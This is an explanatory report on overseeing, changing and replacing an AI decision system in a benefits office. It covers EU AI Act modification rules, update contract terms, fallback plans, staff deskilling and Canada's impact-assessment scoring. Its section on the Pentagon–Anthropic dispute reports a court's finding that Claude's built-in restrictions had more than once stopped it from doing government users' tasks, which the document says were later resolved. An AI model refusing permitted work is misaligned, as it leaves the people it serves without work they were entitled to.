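Changing the system can also give the office new legal duties. *Article 25* of the EU AI Act can turn a deployer, as well as a supplier, into a provider. The office would become the provider if it made a "substantial modification" to its system, or if it gave another system a new purpose that made it high-risk. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would have to cooperate.

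*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants and starts using it to choose employees for promotion. The retailer also feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably substantial. Schnurr considers four smaller changes harder to classify:

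- using the tool for all job roles instead of only entry-level ones;
- retraining it on the past year's applications;
- lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen;
- an update in which the vendor replaces the underlying model.

The benefits office's threshold resembles the shortlist cut-off. Changing it may change the risk to claimants, even though nobody touches the code or the training data. The most sensible reading is that a setting is "foreseen" if the provider assessed the system across the setting's whole range. Before buying, the office should therefore ask which range the assessment covers. Providers have some choice over that range, and a provider that assesses only a narrow one leaves its customers with more of the reassessment to do.

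Some changes that look harmless could also count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, mentions a change of operating system. Schnurr's proposed list of changes that may affect compliance includes changes to human oversight. On that view, the office might make a substantial modification by letting refusals go out after an hour instead of having a caseworker confirm each one, even if the software already offered both modes.

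An office can also become a provider without altering a model. If it instructs a general-purpose language model to recommend which claims to refuse, the new purpose makes the resulting system high-risk. It is less clear whether an office becomes a provider when its caseworkers use a general office assistant to summarise or compare claims. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, but the warning seems fair.

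Separate rules cover retraining the general-purpose model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes European Commission guidelines under which a modification creates a new model if it uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. Whoever makes the change then has duties only for that change, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. A benefits office is very unlikely to retrain a leading model on that scale.

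The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Until it publishes them, an office that uses an AI system should get the provider's view in writing before making any change that the instructions don't clearly allow.

### Changes planned in advance

US medical-device law has a more developed process for expected changes. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

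Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for changing an AI-enabled device should describe each intended change, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided they still detect at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The company would need a new application to use the software for detecting tumours, because the FDA expects a device to keep its intended use.

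The AI Act has a similar but less detailed exception. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. Article 13 requires the provider to describe such changes in the instructions for use, so the benefits office can look them up.

Even a planned change to one system can cause errors in another that uses its output. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The provider of the rating system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system's own provider tested it with the old ratings, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The benefits office should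 likewise check every program that uses its system's income figures, including the fraud filter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A provider can also change or restrict a system its customer depends on. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model overnight, make it refuse more requests or withdraw it, as customers of two Anthropic models found in June 2026. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a customer may treat this influence as a security risk.

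In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A Pentagon memo dated 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results.

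On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic had submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Changing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

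On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority accepted that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

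The California record makes the two incidents look less serious. The refusals it describes affected a public health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

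The courts also applied different definitions. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The one before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's operation, and the majority held that this requires no hostile motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

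*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the appeals ruling treats open licence terms like hostile acts. Thayer and CCIA had filed briefs on opposite sides of the appeal.

The evidence clearly favours Anthropic on whether it could alter a deployed model. The Pentagon's concern about refusals is stronger, because testing before use can't reveal every task that a model will decline. But a customer can respond by choosing another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. The harder legal question is whether the government may also bar its contractors from using the product in their government work.

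On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided on the petition as of 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

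### Contract terms on updates

The Pentagon was technically protected from unwanted updates because it used a fixed copy of the model and tested each new version before using it. The benefits office has less bargaining power, but it should still ask for four contract terms.

*Access for testing.* The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, required the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems and to let outside auditors do so. The government could use this right when an audit, investigation or court case made it necessary, but not for routine testing. The benefits office needs an account where it can run past claims through a new version before that version handles live claims.

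*Notice of updates.* The notice period should be long enough for the office to finish its tests. The office can test efficiently by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims. Suppose they differ on 40. Because each claim can only be granted or refused, exactly one version is right on each of the 40. Caseworkers can decide those claims in eight hours, at 12 minutes each, and learn which version is more accurate. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make. Two weeks would probably be enough for this test, but a new data source or a wider scope would need longer.

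The contract should name the exact version of the system, since a product name may refer to whatever the provider released last. It should also require the office's consent before the provider replaces that version, except for urgent security repairs, which the provider should report at once. The income limit and similar legal figures should be settings separate from the model, so that a change in the law doesn't force the office to accept a new model.

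The right to go back to an earlier version is worthless if the provider has deleted it. The Canadian directive required suppliers to deliver every released version to the department. An office without the hardware to run a large language model can do little with a copy of one, so the benefits office should instead require the provider to keep the previous version ready for, say, six months after each update. Staff should also practise going back, because it can make a fault worse. At Knight Capital, removing the new code spread the fault to servers that had been working properly.

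A small office may struggle to negotiate any of this. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms on cooperation between providers and their customers, which could save each office from drafting its own.

### A procedure for making changes

The office should require more approval and testing for changes that could do more harm or are harder to reverse. Anyone may propose a change, but they should state how many claims it will affect and how many staff hours it will need.

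| Change | Who approves it | What staff retest |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, within the range the provider assessed | Service manager, after checking staff hours | How many claims go to caseworkers, and a sample of those that don't |
| Rule or instruction | Service manager and a lawyer | Past claims it should affect, and some it shouldn't |
| Narrower scope | Duty supervisor alone | Whether the excluded claims reach a caseworker |
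| Wider scope or new data source | Director, with the provider's written view on substantial modification | The new claims or data, with results for different groups of claimants |
| Retraining or new version | Director, with the same written view | Both versions on the same past claims, programs that use the output, and the switch back |

A supervisor can narrow the system's scope without anyone else's approval, because the change may be urgent and means people will handle more of the claims. The supervisor should still check that caseworkers have time for the extra claims. The office should also update any official impact assessment when the system's function or scope changes, as Canada requires of its federal departments.

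The EDPS's checklist advises organisations to reconsider human oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. Suppose the old and new versions each make 50 errors in 1,000 claims a day, but they differ on 40 claims and each is right in 20 of those. The new version then makes 20 errors in claims that the old one got right. If caseworkers catch 25% of familiar errors and 10% of unfamiliar ones, they will catch about 9.5 errors a day after the update, compared with 12.5 before. Three more errors a day will therefore reach claimants, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

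Caseworkers should study those 20 claims alongside the original documents before the new version goes live. A one-hour session for all ten caseworkers would take ten staff hours. The office can then use the new version for 100 claims a day and plant test errors of the new kind among them. If caseworkers catch clearly fewer than the 25% they caught before, the office should train them further or go back to the old version before extending the new one to all claims.

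## Judging the fallback plan

If the old version fails too, or the provider withdraws the system altogether, the benefits office will need its fallback plan, because 1,000 claims a day will still arrive. An assessor can learn very little from a line in a manual such as "staff will revert to manual processing". A usable plan covers six questions.

| Question | A possible answer for the benefits office |
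|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The system has been down for an hour, or a supervisor has halted it |
| What takes over? | A simple income calculator for plain claims, and manual work for the rest |
| Who runs it? | The duty supervisor, with named staff from other teams joining on the second day |
| How long can it last? | Three working days, after which the director must decide on provisional payments |
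| What happens to claims in progress? | Unsent decisions return to the queue, deadlines freeze and current payments continue |
| How does normal service return? | Staff enter their manual decisions, then the system takes new claims, then the backlog |

The switch to the fallback is risky in itself. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the handover between machine and person as a separate hazard. A person may take over too late or without knowing the state of the process, or may leave the handover unfinished. In 2010, at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod led to excessive power within about 40 seconds.

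Events move more slowly in a claims office than in a reactor, but an unfinished handover can harm claimants too. If the system recovers and resumes its queue while caseworkers are deciding the same claims by hand, some people will get two letters with different answers. The plan should therefore name who declares that the fallback has begun and who declares that it has ended.

### Six kinds of fallback

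| Fallback | In the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Caseworkers gather the records and decide | Much too slow for 1,000 claims a day |
| Simpler rule-based system | A program adds up income from tax records and applies the limit | Can handle only plain claims |
| Earlier version | The provider restores last month's system | May run on the same failed servers |
| Second supplier | Another company's system takes over under a standby contract | Costs money all year, and its errors are unfamiliar |
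| Reduced service | Staff decide urgent claims and extend existing awards without review | Everyone else waits |
| Safe halt | No new decisions, while current payments continue | Becomes harmful within weeks |

The right fallback depends on the failure. Restoring an earlier version is the quickest way to fix a bad update, but it doesn't help if the provider's servers are down or the provider has gone bankrupt. A second supplier can cover both cases, but caseworkers will probably miss more of its mistakes at first because they are unfamiliar. Most plans will need at least two kinds of fallback.

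The rule-based program deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose 400 of the day's claims come from people with one employer and complete tax records. If caseworkers confirm the program's sums in 3.6 minutes each, those claims take 24 of the office's 60 staff hours. In the other 36 hours, staff can decide 72 more claims manually, at 30 minutes each. The office then decides 472 claims a day, almost four times as many as it could entirely by hand. However, the program is only useful if someone has entered this year's income limit.

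### Takeover and the minimal risk condition

Carmakers have had to define their fallbacks precisely. If a car still has a driver, the driver may be the fallback. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

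A robotaxi has no driver to take over when a trip can't continue, so it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Ideally the car pulls over, but it may stop where it is. Stopping in place makes sense for a single car on a quiet street, but it can create a new danger on an expressway or when a hundred cars do it at once.

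This happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026 to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives a traffic officer's count of at least 100 affected vehicles. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, the cars had lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. Some stopped on ring roads, where other drivers ran into the back of them. Some passengers spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came, and neither the SOS button nor the phone in the rear screen got them effective help. Police reported no injuries, according to Caixin Global (2026).

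The explanation is unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy by early September. China paused new permits for driverless cars after the outage (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026), and Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan only in August. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection with its on-board system rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

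In San Francisco, the weak point of the fallback plan was the remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about 30% of the city. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis from the US company Waymo stalled. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

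The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

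Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of remote help once an hour. About 17 operators, working without a break, can provide it. If a blackout means each car needs help ten times an hour, the company needs 167. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as a commentary from Stanford CIS points out, which made the streets harder to clear.

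An office's manual procedure can fail in the same way. Ten caseworkers may cope easily with the 20 claims a day that the system can't read, but that is little evidence that they could cope with all 1,000.

A stopped car does not stay safe indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes robotaxis that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, and then blocked the road for hours. Automated systems can also have trouble with other people's fallbacks. When traffic lights fail, police officers direct traffic by hand, and in November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis partly because of problems at junctions under manual control (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The benefits office should likewise check how its system handles a handwritten wage statement from an employer whose payroll software is down.

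### What the rules require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but such plans are only one option among several. The article also concerns how the provider designs the system, so a provider can meet it with a spare server even if the deployer has nobody who can decide a claim when the system fails.

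Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank must have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients. The bank must put the exit plan in writing, test it and review it. It must also identify alternatives in advance, and its contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. Before signing, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

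DORA doesn't apply to a benefits office, but the office could copy most of it. An exit plan differs from an outage plan because the old system won't come back. The office can't take the provider's model with it, so it should keep its own copies of everything a new supplier would need, such as past claims with their correct answers, the written instructions and the planted errors it uses to test staff.

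In the United States, the White House set out a broader principle in October 2022, in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the heading of human alternatives, consideration and fallback, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate. They should also have a person to turn to when the system fails or makes an error. The Blueprint has useful tests for such a fallback:

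- it is timely, with enough staff, and available immediately where delay causes harm;
- it is no more burdensome for the public than the automated route;
- it is effective, meaning that the new decision reaches every part of the system and reverses the consequences of the old one;
- the organisation maintains it for as long as the automated system is in use.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gives the example of an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no readily available human alternative. It also asks organisations to publish average and maximum waiting times, which would reveal a fallback that exists in policy but not in practice.

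The Blueprint was never binding. In March 2024 the White House budget office made part of it mandatory for federal agencies in memorandum M-24-10, which required a human fallback and an opt-out for AI that affects people's rights, where practicable. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that memorandum in January 2025, and in April the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The new version kept human review, appeals and a fail-safe for "high-impact" AI, with qualifications, but dropped the general opt-out. This is a real loss for claimants, because an opt-out could have prevented a wrong decision that they can now only appeal afterwards. Neither memorandum specifies how many people an office needs during an outage.

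### Can people still do the work?

Manual fallback depends on staff still being able to decide cases unaided. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose such skills when they don't use them, and some recent evidence on doctors supports this.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop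 in the adenoma detection rate is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop may reflect a change in the patients rather than a loss of skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for every difference between the patients. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain both declines. Doctors becoming less vigilant in general might also explain them, which is closer to how Budzyń and colleagues interpret the results. In a published reply to letters about the study, they called the study hypothesis-generating.

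*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 provides evidence against such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

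| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, since the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%. The AI also hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it. AI may even have a positive effect on trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with it, although the study covered only six doctors.

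Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two main studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may wear off once people work alone again. This would only partly reassure the benefits office, because an outage begins without warning and may last three days. The office depends on how well its staff work on the first morning, not after months of practice.

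Caseworkers may also lose more skill than the doctors did. The doctors still did the whole examination while the AI pointed things out, but the benefits system gathers the records, does the sums and recommends the answer. Staff turnover makes this worse. If two of the ten caseworkers leave and are replaced each year, after three years about half the team will have joined since the system arrived, and may never have decided a claim without it.

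van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that it is reasonable for people to practise a task less once a machine does it reliably, provided the institution preserves the skills it will need when the machine is absent. The benefits office could ask each caseworker to decide one claim a week entirely by hand. At 30 minutes each, this takes five of the office's 300 weekly staff hours. It also yields about 500 unaided decisions a year, enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points.

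### How fast the backlog grows

Caseworkers take 12 minutes to decide a claim from documents that the system has already collected. Without the system they also have to request the records, do the sums and write the letter, so suppose each claim takes 30 minutes. Ten caseworkers with six hours each can then decide 120 claims a day. Because 1,000 claims arrive each day, the backlog grows by 880 a day and reaches 4,400 after a five-day week. The office would need 84 caseworkers to keep up.

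This shows how long manual work can last. Suppose the office takes claims in order and promises a decision within ten working days. If the outage continues, everyone who applies after about midday on the second day will wait longer than that.

When the outage ends, the office still has 4,400 old claims to review, and reviewing 1,000 new claims at 3.6 minutes each already fills the staff's day. If every caseworker works an extra hour a day, the office can review about 167 old claims a day and clear the backlog in 27 working days. A one-week outage therefore disrupts the office for more than six weeks.

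The office can't decide many more claims, but it can change who suffers from the delay. Suppose 200 of each day's claimants are urgent cases, with no money for food or rent. Sorting claims by urgency takes 30 seconds per claim, or about eight staff hours a day. Alternatively, the office could make a provisional payment of €300 after a three-minute check of the person's identity and stated income, and decide the claim properly later. About 320 of every 1,000 claimants turn out not to be entitled, and the table uses the same share for urgent claimants.

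| Approach over five working days | Claims decided | Claims undecided | Urgent claimants with no decision or money | Paid to people not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 600 | 4,400 | 880 | €0 |
| Urgent claims first | 515 | 4,485 | 485 | €0 |
| Provisional payments to urgent claimants | 415 | 4,585 | 0 | €96,000 |
| Provisional payments to everyone | 100 | 4,900 | 0 | €480,000 |

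Ranking means 85 fewer decisions, but it nearly halves the number of people in serious trouble. Paying the urgent claimants provisionally leaves none of them without money, but the office must recover or write off €96,000. These payments seem well worth it. Paying everyone costs five times as much and helps mainly people who could have waited.

Provisional payment has drawbacks that the table leaves out. The office needs legal authority for it, and asking for €300 back from someone who has spent it on rent can cause the hardship the payment was meant to prevent. The letter should state clearly that the payment is provisional. People may exaggerate their urgency once they learn that it brings money sooner, so the office should check a sample. The sorting must not rely on the system that has just failed. A question on the claim form about food and rent would be enough, as long as staff can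 read the forms without that system.

### Backups that fail together

A standby system from a second supplier gives much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. Suppose each system is down for two working days a year, out of 250. If the failures are unrelated, both will be down together about one day every 62 years. But if one of those two days is caused by an outage at a cloud company that hosts both systems, the office will lose both for a day every year.

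Shared dependencies are easy to miss because the supplier's name on the contract may not reveal them. Two rival products may send their claims to the same language model. An office whose main and standby systems both used Fable 5 would have lost both when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026. An earlier version of a product may need the same login service as the current one. Manual work can also depend on the system, if the claim files are stored on its servers or staff can open payslips only through it.

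An assessor can find these links by making separate lists of what the main system and the fallback need, including models, cloud regions, networks, passwords, contractors and people. If anything on both lists fails, it can disable both systems. The office should ask its suppliers to name the model and the cloud company they use, and to give notice before changing either. It can't remove every shared item, since both systems need electricity, but it can keep the most basic fallback as independent as possible. A daily copy of current recipients' names, payment details and award dates, kept on a computer in the office, would let staff keep paying people through almost any failure elsewhere. These records are sensitive, so the copy needs encryption and strict limits on who can open it.

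### Running a fallback exercise

A stop drill only shows whether staff can halt the system, so the office also needs a fallback exercise to test whether they can work without it. Halting everything for a day would create a backlog of 880 claims, so the office should start by having just two caseworkers work without the system. The other eight would have just under three minutes for each remaining claim that day, which is uncomfortable but tolerable a few times a year.

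1. Choose the two caseworkers at random on the morning itself. Volunteers are likely to be the most confident.
2. Block their access to the system and to everything on its list of dependencies, including the shared login if possible.
3. Give them newly arrived claims, some urgent ones, and a few that the system has half finished.
4. Record how long each decision takes and everything they have to ask for.
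5. Have an experienced colleague decide the same claims separately, and compare the answers before any letter goes out.
6. At the end of the day, enter the decisions into the system and check that each claimant gets one letter and one payment.

At 30 minutes per claim, the two would decide 24 claims. That is too few to measure their accuracy, which the weekly unaided claims measure better, but enough to expose practical faults. They might find that the paper form still shows last year's income limit, or that only one person knows the password for the tax records.

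The exercise also checks the assumption that each decision takes 30 minutes, which the whole plan depends on. If decisions take 45 minutes, the full team could decide only 80 claims a day. The backlog would grow only slightly faster, by 920 claims a day instead of 880. But the office would have a third less capacity for urgent claims, and the director would have to approve provisional payments on the first day instead of the fourth.

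## Scoring human control in an official assessment

Planting errors, running stop drills and practising without the system all take staff time, and each gives a separate result. A government with hundreds of systems may want something quicker, such as a questionnaire. Canada's federal government uses one and turns the answers into a score, which helps determine whether a person has to make the final decision.

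The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also sets Canada's contract terms for access to proprietary systems. The tool's users include the employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024).

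Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that contribute to a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by calling its system decision support. One of the guide's examples is a system that recommends approving or denying benefit applications.

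The directive does not cover systems that only do calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. If the benefits office were a Canadian department, this exclusion might apply to its simple fallback program, which adds up income and applies the limit. About 400 claims a day would depend on that program during an outage, so the office should test it anyway.

### How the score works

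| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation, such as data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
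| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A department with 61 points gets no deduction. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level. A score of 25% or less is Level I (little or no impact), above 25% and up to 50% is Level II (moderate impact), above 50% and up to 75% is Level III (high impact), and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact).

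The assessment has no separate area for human control. Its part on procedural fairness covers audit trails, the reasons a system gives for its decisions, and the ways a client can challenge those decisions. Two departments can get the same total score with very different answers on these points, so an assessor should read the individual answers as well as the score.

Under these weights, a system with the maximum score for both its type of decision and its impact on people would also get only 60 points from those two areas, which is 36% of the total, or Level II. It would need about 26 more points, perhaps from the questions on data, to reach Level III. A real system with such serious effects would probably score points elsewhere, but the sensitivity of its data shouldn't determine whether a person has to make the decision.

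The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing the Employment Insurance workload. Under an older version of the assessment tool, the system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I with no deduction. More mitigation could not have lowered its level, so the score gave the department no reason to do more. According to the document, officers recalculate a file if the client inquires about it, which helps only clients who suspect a mistake.

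### What each level requires

The directive links these levels to duties. The table combines the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text with revisions that officials proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Levels I and II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision, 2023 | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person | A person |
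| Human role, 2024 proposal | People help with quality assurance and can override decisions | People review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them | As for Level III |
| Approval to operate, 2023 | No special approval | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Approval to operate, 2024 proposal | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

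The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments increased transparency, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. A department should therefore check the amended text for its exact duties. Higher impact levels still require more human involvement, according to the tool's guidance, which was updated in May 2026.

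The most useful idea in the 2024 proposal was that departments should record every human override, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to find and correct problems. If half of an office's overrides concerned travel refunds, for example, the office would soon notice. It could then fix the refund rule, which would help claimants whose caseworkers had missed the error.

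The 2023 text required no continuity planning at Level I. At higher levels, departments had to establish recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case the system was unavailable. This requirement was earlier called contingency planning, and the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended aligning its terminology with the government's security policy. That may be why it reads like a task for the IT department. The requirement did not cover whether officers could still decide cases by hand, or whether anyone had tried the plan.

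Neither text expressly requires that staff be able to halt a system, so a department could have a person make every final decision and still have no quick way to stop a faulty system from sending bad recommendations.

### Losing the human decision at 90 points

Suppose the benefits office's system has a raw score of 90. This is 53% of 169, or Level III, so a person has to make every final decision. The office then earns 62 mitigation points, which lower its score to 76.5. This is 45%, or Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the system may decide claims without direct human involvement, and the office no longer needs the deputy head's approval.

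The same deduction has quite different effects on other systems:

| Raw score | Level without deduction | Level with deduction | Main effect under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | II (27%) | I (23%) | No outside expert has to review the system |
| 90 | III (53%) | II (45%) | No person has to make the final decision |
| 110 | III (65%) | III (55%) | None |
| 140 | IV (83%) | III (70%) | The deputy head can approve it instead of the Treasury Board |

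An assessment could reasonably let good mitigation reduce human involvement, because approving every claim may be a poor use of staff time. The office's caseworkers catch 25% of wrong recommendations, so they miss 37 or 38 of the day's 50. At Level II, they could spend their time on only the 200 least certain claims, which contain 35 of the errors. If they caught at least 13 of those 35, fewer errors would remain than when they approve every claim.

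But the deduction doesn't depend on any such plan. The office can lose 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still qualify. Consultations are worth only ten, so it could consult nobody and still get the full deduction. It could also earn many of its points for good privacy practices, which don't help a caseworker spot a wrong refusal.

The deduction also treats all the office's decisions alike. Where the law requires an official to exercise discretion, as in the hardship claims, that duty would still apply after the drop to Level II, but an office that looked only at its score could easily overlook it.

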